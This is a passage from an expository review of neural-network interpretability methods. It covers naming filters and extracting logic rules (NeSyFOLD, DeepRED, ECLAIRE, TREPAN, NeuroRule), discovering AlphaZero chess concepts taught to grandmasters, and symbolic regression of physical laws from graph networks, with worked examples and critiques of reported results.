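| A | 9.1 (true) | 6.0 (true) | 0.4 (false) | bedroom |
| B | 8.2 (true) | 5.1 (true) | 7.3 (true) | bathroom |
| C | 0.7 (false) | 4.4 (true) | 0.9 (false) | living room |
| D | 7.7 (true) | 3.8 (true) | 1.2 (false) | bedroom |

A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then searches this table for combinations of conditions that separate the classes. It can include exceptions, so a rule may say that a conclusion normally holds unless some further condition is true. From the four photos it could produce:

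```
bedroom(X) if filter12(X) and filter47(X) and not filter80(X)
```

The filters still need names. NeSyFOLD takes the photos to which a filter responds most strongly and compares the region of the response with a map in which people have labelled every pixel as bed, lamp, wall and so on. The object that overlaps most with the response supplies the name. If the best matches are bed, pillow and sink, the rule becomes:

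```
bedroom(X) if bed(X) and pillow(X) and not sink(X)
```

Anyone can read this rule and argue with it. A person could object that some bedrooms have a sink, look for photos of such rooms and see whether the system gets them wrong.

When the system classifies a new photo, it runs the network to compute filter 12 and counts `bed` as true if the value is above 5. A person applying the written rule looks for a bed instead. The two versions of the rule agree only where the filter and the person agree about beds. Researchers measure the system's fidelity with the filter version, so the result is weak evidence of how well a person using the written rule would predict the network's output.

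Turning activations into true or false also discards information that the network used. Suppose the original network computed its bedroom score as 0.5 × filter 12 + 0.3 × filter 47 − 0.4 × filter 80, and classified a photo as a bedroom if the score was above 3. A photo filled by a huge bed might produce responses of 20, 2 and 1 from these filters. The network's score would be 10.2, well above 3, but the rule would reject the photo because filter 47 falls short of its threshold. In the network, strong evidence for a bed can make up for a missing pillow, but the rule treats responses of 20 and 5.1 as the same. Reducing each grid to one number also loses the position of the response, so the rule can't distinguish a pillow on the bed from one on the floor.

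More thresholds could recover some of this, with separate predicates for "some bed" and "a lot of bed", but the rules would be longer. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) met the same problem in *ERIC*, which approximates several layers of a convolutional network with a logic program. The program's accuracy tracked the network's, but information was lost, especially when they chained approximations of several layers together or reduced the lower layers' activations to true or false. Tigges and colleagues found that a model performs almost as well when its weak activations are set to zero, which gives some support for high thresholds. Their result doesn't settle the matter, because they kept the exact values of the strong activations, whereas NeSyFOLD replaces those with "true".

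A label can be wrong even when the threshold is right. A filter that responds to pale, creased fabric may be labelled "pillow" because it overlaps well with pillows in the photos used to name it, and then respond to a towel. The label also has to come from the map of labelled pixels. If the filter responds to soft light from the side and the map has no entry for light, the filter gets the name of whatever object the light usually falls on.

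The cat-and-car neuron may be mislabelled. *Media Monitor* reports Cammarata's current view that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the label "cat face or car front" would fit the photos that researchers looked at but would poorly predict the neuron's response to other V shapes, such as a folded paper fan. Cammarata describes a similar case in a language model. A neuron for the Titanic also seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The description tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

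The remedy is to test a label on cases chosen to break it. One can paint out the pillow, add a towel, and see whether the filter responds as its name implies. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) used a network that reads handwritten symbols on a tic-tac-toe grid and learns formulas over them. The researchers checked whether each of three output units responded consistently to X, O or a blank cell, named the units accordingly, and then tested the extracted formulas. This was easier than naming filters for bedroom scenes, which have no fixed list of possible contents. Each square on the grid can only be one of three things, so a wrong name would soon become obvious.

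### Concepts without a human word

NeSyFOLD can only give a filter a name that people already have. Chess is a good place to look for concepts without names, because players have written down their ideas for centuries and programs have long been stronger than any human. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster strength. The network's early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain concepts that people lack, although the drop shows only that human concepts are harder to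 recover there.

The preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a direct search for the missing concepts. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations that explains why the model chooses one plan over another.

AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Whatever the stronger version knew about these positions, it had learned late in training. For each position they took the best line of play from the search and a worse line that the search had rejected. They then looked for weights v, one per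 neuron, that solved this problem:

```
minimise    |v1| + |v2| + |v3| + ...
such that   v·(activations in the best line at step t)
            ≥ v·(activations in the worse line at step t)   for every step t
```

The condition requires the concept to be more present in the good plan than in the bad one at every step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Minimising the sum of absolute weights pushes most weights to zero, which fits their definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge containing nothing irrelevant. In practice, the inequality also needs a margin, because all-zero weights would otherwise satisfy it.

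An invented example with three neurons and a margin of 1 shows how the conditions narrow the answer. At the first step, subtracting the activations in the worse line from those in the best line gives (1, 0, −3). The solution with the smallest total absolute weight is v = (0, 0, −1/3), which uses only the third neuron and scores exactly 1. At the second step the differences are (1, 0, 1), so the same v scores −1/3 and fails. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are (1, 0, 0), because only the first neuron consistently distinguished the good plan. Schut and colleagues added further conditions by comparing the best line with worse lines that branched off from it at later moves.

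The researchers focused on two layers where AlphaZero's own games seemed richer than human ones. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network, then counted the independent directions that each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, they found 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for the grandmasters. In the layer that chooses moves, they found 6,771 and 6,544.

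Most of the vectors this produced were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they collected prototypes, which are positions that satisfy the concept's conditions. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, which indicates that the prototypes had something in common that a network could learn. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

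To test whether each concept was novel, the researchers tried to rebuild its vector from a limited number of the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the same number of directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter. Of 1,000 initial candidates, about 17 would survive both filters.

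The novelty filter compares games, but grandmasters' games reflect only part of what they know. A player may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it, or think it too risky against a human opponent. The filter also describes human games using AlphaZero's activations, so it could miss a human concept that AlphaZero cannot represent.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and suggested the best continuation in each puzzle. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's chosen lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

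| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper reports a gain of 6% for the fourth grandmaster, but its counts give 9 percentage points. Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

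All four players improved, which is encouraging, but the numbers are very small. For a player with 12 puzzles, one more correct answer raises the score by about eight percentage points, and the largest gain came from the player who began at zero and so couldn't get worse. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too low, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls making a net gain of 11 puzzles, an ordinary standard error across the concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain would still be more than twice the error, so it is probably not pure luck, but the evidence is considerably weaker than it would be with an error of 0.12.

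The study also had no human control group. Only networks trained on random positions. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to such positions, so nobody knows how much of the players' improvement came from the particular concepts. The players may have noticed that the answers tended to be slow, strange-looking moves and started looking for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and reply that champions routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, though a champion who has just missed all 12 puzzles has a good reason to look harder for them. The first and second sets of puzzles could also have differed in difficulty, even though Schut and colleagues assigned the puzzles at random. They describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

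The grandmasters learned from examples, without being given a rule. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn exposes Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Without the pawn on h6, White would be losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice on the same side as White's king.

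Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving the placement of one's pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They concede that it isn't immediately clear what the two positions have in common. As a partial substitute for a definition, they drew a graph linking the concept to ones that people have already named. The concept has positive links to White's space on the board and to the recapture of pieces.

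A program could still use the vector as a predicate under an invented name, much as an ILP system uses p1. A reader of the grandparent program soon sees that p1 means "parent of". But to find out whether the vector's concept applies to a new chess position, one would have to run AlphaZero's search and compare the activations along its lines of play. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, although nobody had been able to say exactly what the examples had in common.

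## Extracting rules and decision trees

After a network's units have been named, producing rules still requires working out how the units relate to the output, which is only implicit in the weights. NeSyFOLD recovers some of these relations by fitting rules to a table of filter activations. Researchers have worked on extracting rules from networks since the late 1980s, mostly with tabular data, where each example is a row of named quantities such as age or blood pressure. Predicates like "age is above 60" come directly from these quantities, so nobody has to find and name them first.

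Decompositional methods translate a neural network's units into rules layer by layer. Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the results, without examining its internal structure.

### Translating one unit

Suppose a unit has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 (false) or 1 (true). It computes 3a + 2b + 2c and fires if the total exceeds its threshold.

| True inputs | Total | Fires above 4 | Fires above 3.5 |
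|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no | no |
| b alone, or c alone | 2 | no | no |
| a alone | 3 | no | no |
| b and c | 4 | no | yes |
| a and b, or a and c | 5 | yes | yes |
| all three | 7 | yes | yes |

With the threshold at 4, the unit computes "a and (b or c)". Lowering the threshold to 3.5 lets b and c together fire the unit without a, so the rule becomes "any two of the three". Input a still has the largest weight, but it now matters no more than the others, which the weights alone don't show.

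For a larger unit, a program can search for sets of inputs that are enough to fire it regardless of the other inputs. A unit with 20 inputs has more than a million sets to consider. The search can also produce a very long list of rules. If the unit fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true, describing it with rules that use only "and" takes 184,756 of them.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, avoided much of this by allowing rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions". Their program groups inputs with similar weights, gives each group its average weight and drops groups that can't affect the result. In one of their examples, a unit has four inputs with weights near 1.1 and three with weights near 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. One strong input plus all four weak ones gives 10.5, which is too low, while two strong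 inputs alone give 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least two of the three strong inputs".

These networks were unusually easy to translate because they had started as rules. The KBANN system converted rules from the biological literature into a network, with a unit for each condition and conclusion, and training then corrected the weights. Towell and Shavlik assumed that training had not changed what the units meant, so they could reuse the original names. One set of starting rules, for recognising promoters (the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), found none of the 53 promoters in the data. The rules extracted after training were about as accurate on new sequences as the network.

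On a second DNA task, the extracted rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples. They agreed on 95% of the examples the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. Such rules are a reasonable way to learn about DNA, but they reveal few of the network's mistakes.

Towell and Shavlik also assumed that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. Units in current networks usually take a range of values, which can make a rule misleading. With the threshold at 4, the rule "a and (b or c)" requires input a to be on. But if b and c are both 1, the unit fires even when a is only 0.1.

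### Why rules multiply with depth

Combining layers creates a worse problem. Suppose every unit in a network turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on, and no two units share an input. If rules can join conditions only with "and", a unit with inputs a, b and c needs three rules: a and b, a and c, b and c. Now suppose a, b and c are themselves such units. The network can meet each condition in three ways, so each of the three rules becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules, for a total of 27. Each of these has four conditions, so another layer multiplies the total by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

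| Layers | Units | Rules about the inputs | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 2,187 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 14,348,907 | 16 |

Forty "any two of three" statements describe the four-layer network completely if each unit has a name, just as naming "parent of" shortened the definition of "great-grandparent". The description needs millions of rules only when it can mention nothing but the original inputs. A KBANN network already has names for its intermediate units, but in most networks somebody has to find them.

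Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen's *DeepRED* (2016) does the full substitution. It uses decision trees, flow charts of tests that end in a conclusion. Each path through a tree is a rule. DeepRED first builds a tree that predicts the network's output from the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. This might give the rule "class 1 if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6". It then builds a tree for each of those conditions, using the layer below to predict when, for example, unit 2 is above 0.5, and continues down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into one another and deletes contradictions and repetitions. The thresholds are learned from the data, so the units no longer have to be fully on or off.

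About 46% of DeepRED's test runs ran out of memory or time. Its best result was on a network that detects whether an odd number of eight inputs are true. Given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, whereas an ordinary tree learner given the network's outputs never did better than chance. But Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand. The perfect description also had 128 rules of eight conditions each, where a person would say "an odd number are true". DeepRED can't express that because each of its conditions compares one input with a threshold.

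*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduces ECLAIRE, a program that avoids this multiplication. It also learns rules from hidden layers to the output. Suppose one of these rules has three conditions, and describing each condition in terms of the inputs takes four rules. DeepRED would combine them into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules. ECLAIRE instead trains one tree to predict from the inputs when all three conditions hold. If that tree yields four rules, the total is four. ECLAIRE does this separately for every hidden layer and pools the results.

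The researchers compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a simple closed-box method that fits a tree to the network's outputs on the training examples. Each cell below gives the fidelity and the average number of rules.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Closed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial "exactly one of two" | 88.1%, 9,150 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 92.3%, 4,141 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
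| Telescope signals (MAGIC) | 81.0%, 5,143 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 86.4%, 263 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 4.1%, 16,203 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

DeepRED's count for MiniBooNE is low because it needed severe trimming to finish within six hours. The table omits a second breast cancer task because 91% of its tumours were of one type, which makes fidelity uninformative.

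In the artificial task, each example had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer was "yes" if exactly one of the first two was above 0.5. Neither number helps predict the answer without the other, so no single split improves a tree's predictions, and the tree learner stopped with one default rule. The network had already combined the two numbers in its hidden layers, and ECLAIRE could use the result, which is a good argument for using a network's hidden layers to extract rules. On the other three two-class tasks, though, using them improved fidelity by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points over treating the network as a closed box, and produced two to ten times as many rules.

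All the methods did badly at recognizing letters. The network was 95% accurate, but DeepRED's rules were no better than guessing among 26 letters. Even an improved ECLAIRE, which also learned rules directly from the inputs, reached a fidelity of only 64.7% with 1,842 rules. Each letter was a row of 16 measurements, not an image, so these methods can fail even on tabular data.

ECLAIRE's output is also harder to read than one would expect from the number of rules. When an example matches several rules with different conclusions, ECLAIRE uses the majority conclusion. A reader who finds one matching rule among the 396 for the telescope therefore has to find all the others that match before drawing a conclusion.

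### TREPAN and the closed box

The closed-box method in that comparison used only examples that the researchers already had. But a network can also label inputs that nobody has collected. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, took advantage of this in 1996 with a program called TREPAN. It begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's own outputs, and then grows a decision tree from a single node:

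1. **Choose a node to expand.** TREPAN picks the node where a further split could improve fidelity the most. It multiplies the share of inputs that reach a node by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. If 40% of inputs reach node A and the tree disagrees on a tenth of them, A scores 0.04. If 10% reach node B and the tree disagrees on half, B scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands B.
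2. **Generate inputs that reach it.** Suppose that only patients over 60 with high cholesterol reach node B. TREPAN invents more such patients by drawing each value at random, with values that are common in the training data coming up more often, until it has at least 1,000 real and invented examples.
3. **Query the network.** The network's output for each invented patient becomes that patient's label.
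4. **Choose a split.** TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the classes, such as "blood pressure above 140". It then tries to improve the test by adding conditions, which can turn it into "at least two of these three". Such a split can express the unit with a threshold of 3.5 in one step.
5. **Stop.** A node becomes a final leaf once the queries show, with high confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. The whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

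Ordinary tree learners divide the training data at each split, so their lowest splits may depend on a handful of examples. TREPAN avoids this problem because it can always generate more inputs.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on two DNA tasks, heart disease and votes in the US Congress. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and the trees averaged 9 to 12 splits. For heart disease, the network was 84.5% accurate, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree learned directly from the patients' records 71.0%. In the largest task, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, the tree learned from raw data had 155 splits and TREPAN's had 10, though some of those were "at least M of N" tests with several conditions. The networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 40 hidden units.

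The invented inputs are also a weakness because TREPAN draws each value separately and may produce a patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 40 kg. The network will still output a diagnosis, but its training gives no reason to trust it, and the tree may use some of its few splits to reproduce that diagnosis.

### NeuroRule

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets instead of growing trees. They keep a population of 100 rule sets and score each by the share of examples on which it agrees with the network. Over 200 generations, the program recombines and randomly alters the rules, with higher-scoring sets more likely to pass theirs on. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions in total.

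They used three medical tables, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, and a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They trained the network on patients whose measurements fell in the middle of the range, then tested both it and the rules on other patients from the middle and on patients with extreme values. They repeated this with the middle defined as 80%, 90% and 95% of the data. These are the accuracies for the 90% division, with rules from the version that favours brevity:

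| Data | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, extremes | Rules, extremes | Conditions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 |

Rule sets evolved for agreement alone had 73, 75 and 101 conditions. Favoring shorter rule sets lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, and in half of the comparisons it didn't lower accuracy at all. Kodavanti and colleagues chose each run's rule set by its accuracy on the middle patients, so the figures for those patients may be slightly too high.

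Although agreement with the network guided the search, the paper reports only accuracy and gives no figure for fidelity on held-out patients. The rules are evidently good at diagnosis, but these figures don't show how well the rules describe the network, since two models that are each 87% accurate may be wrong about quite different patients.

On the breast cancer data, a rule set with about two conditions came within two points of the network. The network had apparently learned little of use beyond a couple of thresholds, which made extraction easy and the result a little disappointing.

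Across all three divisions of the data, the short rule sets were more accurate than the network in seven of nine tests on patients with extreme values, but in only one of nine on patients with values in the middle. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that concise rules capture general principles, while networks also fit details of their training data. Another possibility is that thresholds happen to suit these tables. If a large tumour is dangerous, a very large one usually is too, and a rule that tests for "above this size" gives the same answer however large the tumour gets. A network's output can drift once its inputs leave the range of its training data. For a quantity such as body temperature, where both extremes are dangerous, a single threshold might do much worse. The experiment used only one simple type of network, so it can't separate these explanations, but it does show that rules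 extracted from a network can be more accurate than the network itself.

### Imitating the network or fitting the data

Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rule sets directly on the patients' recorded diagnoses. When there was no pressure to keep rule sets short, those that imitated the network were more accurate than those evolved on the diagnoses in 15 of 18 comparisons, by 0.2 to 3 points, even though the network was an imperfect summary of the diagnoses. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing out noise. Suppose a patient with every sign of heart disease is wrongly recorded as healthy. A rule learner working from the records may add a special rule for that patient. The network will probably label the patient as ill, like similar patients, so a learner that imitates it doesn't need the special rule.

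If this is right, imitation's advantage should shrink when special rules are discouraged in other ways, and it did when both kinds of rule set also had to be short. Imitation then won only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Older results are mixed too. TREPAN's trees beat trees learned from raw data on all four of its tasks, but TREPAN also had extra examples to learn from. The closed-box method in the ECLAIRE experiments had no extra examples. Leaving aside the artificial task, it beat learning from the raw data on two tasks and lost on three. Imitation is worth trying, but it doesn't reliably produce more accurate rules.

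Sometimes the original data is private or lost, so rules can only be learned by imitating the network. Kodavanti and colleagues did this by evolving rules from random inputs that the network had labelled. On patients from the middle, these rules were always less accurate than rules evolved from real patients, by 0.7 to 7.5 points. The researchers attribute the drop to the rules copying the network's errors in regions where it had little training data and was often wrong. TREPAN can have the same problem because it also generates unrealistic patients, such as the one who is 190 cm tall and weighs 40 kg. But it at least draws common values more often, whereas NeuroRule sampled anywhere between each measurement's minimum and maximum.

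### Images, text and larger models

Almost all of these successes involve small networks and inputs that people already understand. DeepRED's experiments included handwritten digits, with the task simplified to deciding whether an image shows a 1. Only 4 of 21 runs finished, and DeepRED couldn't process the network trained on this task without first discarding the less important pixels. Faster computers would shorten the running time but wouldn't improve the rules. A rule such as "The image is a 1 if pixel 406 is brighter than 0.3 and pixel 290 is darker than 0.1" may be correct, but nobody can learn from it what a 1 looks like, and it may fail if the digit moves slightly to the left.

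Text has a similar problem, since the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. Kodavanti and colleagues leave images, language and embeddings (lists of numbers that models use to represent words and other inputs) to future work. In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extract rules from networks that contain specially designed units. They also put such units into a small language model, but warn that rules over its internal activations would have limited meaning for a reader.

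Translating a large language model layer by layer looks hopeless. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on a single token, and the toy network above produced 14 million rules from 40 units. A more promising approach is to find meaningful concepts first, put their values in a table and then apply a tabular method, as NeSyFOLD does. The 397 medical concepts that Holland and colleagues found in scans and records could serve as columns for TREPAN or NeuroRule. People could then apply the rules by hand, but the reliability of the results would depend on how well each concept's name matched what it measured. None of these experiments suggests that readable rules could cover a language model's whole behaviour.

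### Choosing a method

People who can use a model only over the internet can't see its weights, so they have to query it. Even for people who have the weights, it makes sense to start by fitting a decision tree to the model's inputs and outputs, because this takes little computation and often works nearly as well as examining the network's internals. Examining the internals is most likely to help when the tree fails because the inputs matter only in combination.

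A method that looks inside a network can still produce rules that describe only its behaviour. DeepRED's intermediate rules describe steps in the computation, but its final rules, like TREPAN's, mention only inputs and outputs. Someone interested in the mechanism should keep the intermediate rules and try to name the units in them. Someone who also controls the training can use the approach in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026), which trains networks whose units correspond to logical operations, so that people can read a formula from the finished network.

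How long a rule set can be depends on what the reader wants to do with it. On the telescope data, 58 closed-box rules had a fidelity of 85.4%, and ECLAIRE's 396 rules had 87.4%. An auditor with a computer might want the extra two points, but a person learning to recognise the signals would be better off with 58 rules or fewer. Short rule sets are also easier to check, although proving that even one rule holds for every possible input can be difficult.

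A short list of rules can still be hard to understand. Gamal El-Din and colleagues almost matched ECLAIRE's accuracy on the telescope data with only 44 rules, which averaged fewer than two conditions each. They extracted these rules from a second network, which they had trained to imitate the original one, and used a small decision tree for inputs that matched no rule. Each condition requires a weighted sum of up to three measurements to fall between two limits, for example "0.6 × length − 0.3 × width + 0.2 × brightness is between 1.1 and 2.4". A person can check such a condition with a calculator, but it is much harder to see what it means than "length is above 40".

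## Recovering equations, programs and proofs

DeepRED needed 128 rules to describe a network that detects whether an odd number of eight inputs are true. A short program can detect this for any number of inputs, using one variable that starts at 0 and flips between 0 and 1 whenever a true input arrives. Rules are also clumsy for quantities that vary smoothly. The formula 1/r² describes how gravity weakens with distance r, but a rule set would need a long list of entries such as "if the distance is between 2 and 2.1, the force is about 0.24".

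### Searching for a formula

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as y = ax + b, and the algorithm finds the best values for the constants. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. According to King, genetic programming is one of the most successful general approaches. It treats each candidate formula as a tree of operations and evolves a population of these trees, as NeuroRule does with rule sets.

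A search that rewarded only accuracy would produce very long formulas, because extra terms can always fit a little more of the noise. Symbolic regression programs therefore report the best formula they have found at each length, and somebody has to choose among them. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula at which the error dropped most steeply for each unit of added length:

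```
score = (ln(previous error) − ln(error)) / (length − previous length)
```

*An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows the rule at work. The researchers trained a neural ODE, a network that learns how fast the quantities in a system change, and ran the program PySR on its output. These were the shortest formulas for one of the quantities:

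| Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00630 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.00455 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.00328 | 0.327 |
| 4 | 0.00111 | 1.084 |
| 6 | 0.00069 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.00040 | 0.271 |

The formula of length 4, a constant minus a variable, had the highest score because it cut the error by two thirds while adding one unit of length. The formula of length 8 had slightly more than a third of that error but was four units longer. The score is only a rule of thumb. The researchers marked the highest-scoring equation separately from the one closest in structure to the true law, which they could identify only because they already knew the law. The errors in the table measure the distance from the network's output, not from the true values.

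### Fitting formulas to the parts of a network

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operators, so symbolic regression alone can't handle data with hundreds of inputs. Cranmer and colleagues addressed this by first training a network made of separate parts, then fitting a formula to each part. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions, and finding each one means searching a billion formulas. Searching for both at once means trying a billion times a billion combinations. If a network has learned the two functions as separate parts, they can be searched for one at a time, which means trying only two billion formulas in total.

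They used a graph network, which represents bodies as nodes and connects the ones that may affect each other. To predict how a body will accelerate, the network works in three steps:

1. A message function takes the properties of two connected bodies and computes a message, which is a list of numbers.
2. The network adds up all the messages that arrive at a body.
3. A node function takes that sum and the body's own properties, and computes the acceleration.

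Newton's mechanics has the same form, with forces as the messages and division by mass as the node function, but a trained network need not use forces as its messages. When each message could contain 100 numbers, the true forces explained less than 4% of the variation in the most variable of those numbers. When Cranmer and colleagues limited each message to as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, two or three, the forces explained at least 94%. They also tried keeping the 100 numbers but penalising large values, as a sparse autoencoder does. This worked almost perfectly for springs and for two gravity-like forces, but for electric charges the forces explained less than 1%.

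For springs in two dimensions, symbolic regression on one number in the message gave this formula:

```
message ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025
```

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two bodies, and r is the straight-line distance. Treating 1.36 and 1.37 as equal and dropping the tiny constant gives (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r × (r − 1). The first factor depends only on direction, and the second is how far the spring has stretched beyond its resting length of 1. This is the ordinary spring law that the researchers had put into the simulation. The horizontal and vertical parts are mixed because the network's axes did not have to match the simulation's.

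Finally, Cranmer and colleagues replaced the learned functions with the formulas and refitted the constants to the original data, so that small errors in the separate fits wouldn't accumulate. The method didn't recover every law, and it failed more often when the messages hadn't become compact.

### A formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer they didn't know. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms stars. Using a simulated universe with 215,854 halos, they trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity, the excess of matter there relative to the average, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. Only one number in each message turned out to be informative. The extracted formula was:

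```
overdensity of halo i = C1 + e / (C2 + C3 × Mi)
e = sum over neighbours j of (C4 + Mj) / (C5 + (C6 × distance from i to j)^C7)
```

M stands for a halo's mass and C1 to C7 are fitted constants. Each neighbour contributes more if it is heavy and less if it is far away, and the formula then adjusts the total for the halo's own mass. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula that adds up all the mass within a fixed distance. The comparison somewhat favours the new formula, because the hand-designed one had only three constants to fit. Cranmer and colleagues could explain why nearer neighbours should count for more, but found the other differences from the hand-designed formula less clear.

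They then removed the densest 20% of halos, trained a new network on the rest and extracted a formula again. It had the same form as before. These are the average errors:

| | Halos in the training range | Denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's inside the training range and 37% lower outside it. NeuroRule's short rule sets showed a similar pattern on patients with extreme measurements. One likely reason is that many networks' predictions continue in straight lines beyond their training data, whereas a formula's predictions keep following its curve. Following the curve helps only if it has the right shape, and a single test on simulated halos can't show how often that is the case.

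### Symbolic regression since 2020

The formulas these programs find vary greatly in readability. In the comparisons in *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), PySR found the tidy formula e^(1.2x₃) + sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) for one test problem and a long expression of nested hyperbolic functions for another. Another method, SeTGAP, gave nearly the same answer to the first problem but subtracted 6.283 inside the sine. The subtraction makes no difference because 6.283 is 2π, a full turn, but a reader has to notice that.

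Search programs may also discard good formulas. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (2026) attributes some failures to badly fitted constants. Suppose the true formula is sin(5x) and the program tries sin(ax) with a = 3. Over a long range, sin(3x) fits worse than a flat line at zero, so the program may reject sin(ax) before it finds a = 5.

Some newer methods use the network only to clean data. *Neural Symbollic Regression Using Deep Learning and Sparse Modelling* (2026) trains a network to fit a smooth curve through noisy measurements, then searches separately for a formula with few terms. This should make the search more stable, but the formula will also miss anything the smoothing removes. King also describes Science-Gym, a 2026 benchmark in which AI agents must design experiments and collect their own data before inferring an equation. This task is closer to what a scientist does and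 further from interpreting an already trained model.

### Turning a recurrent network into a program

Formulas have no loops or memory, so they can't describe a procedure such as adding two long numbers digit by digit. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts such procedures from recurrent networks and writes them in Python. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. After each item, it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it uses to compute its output.

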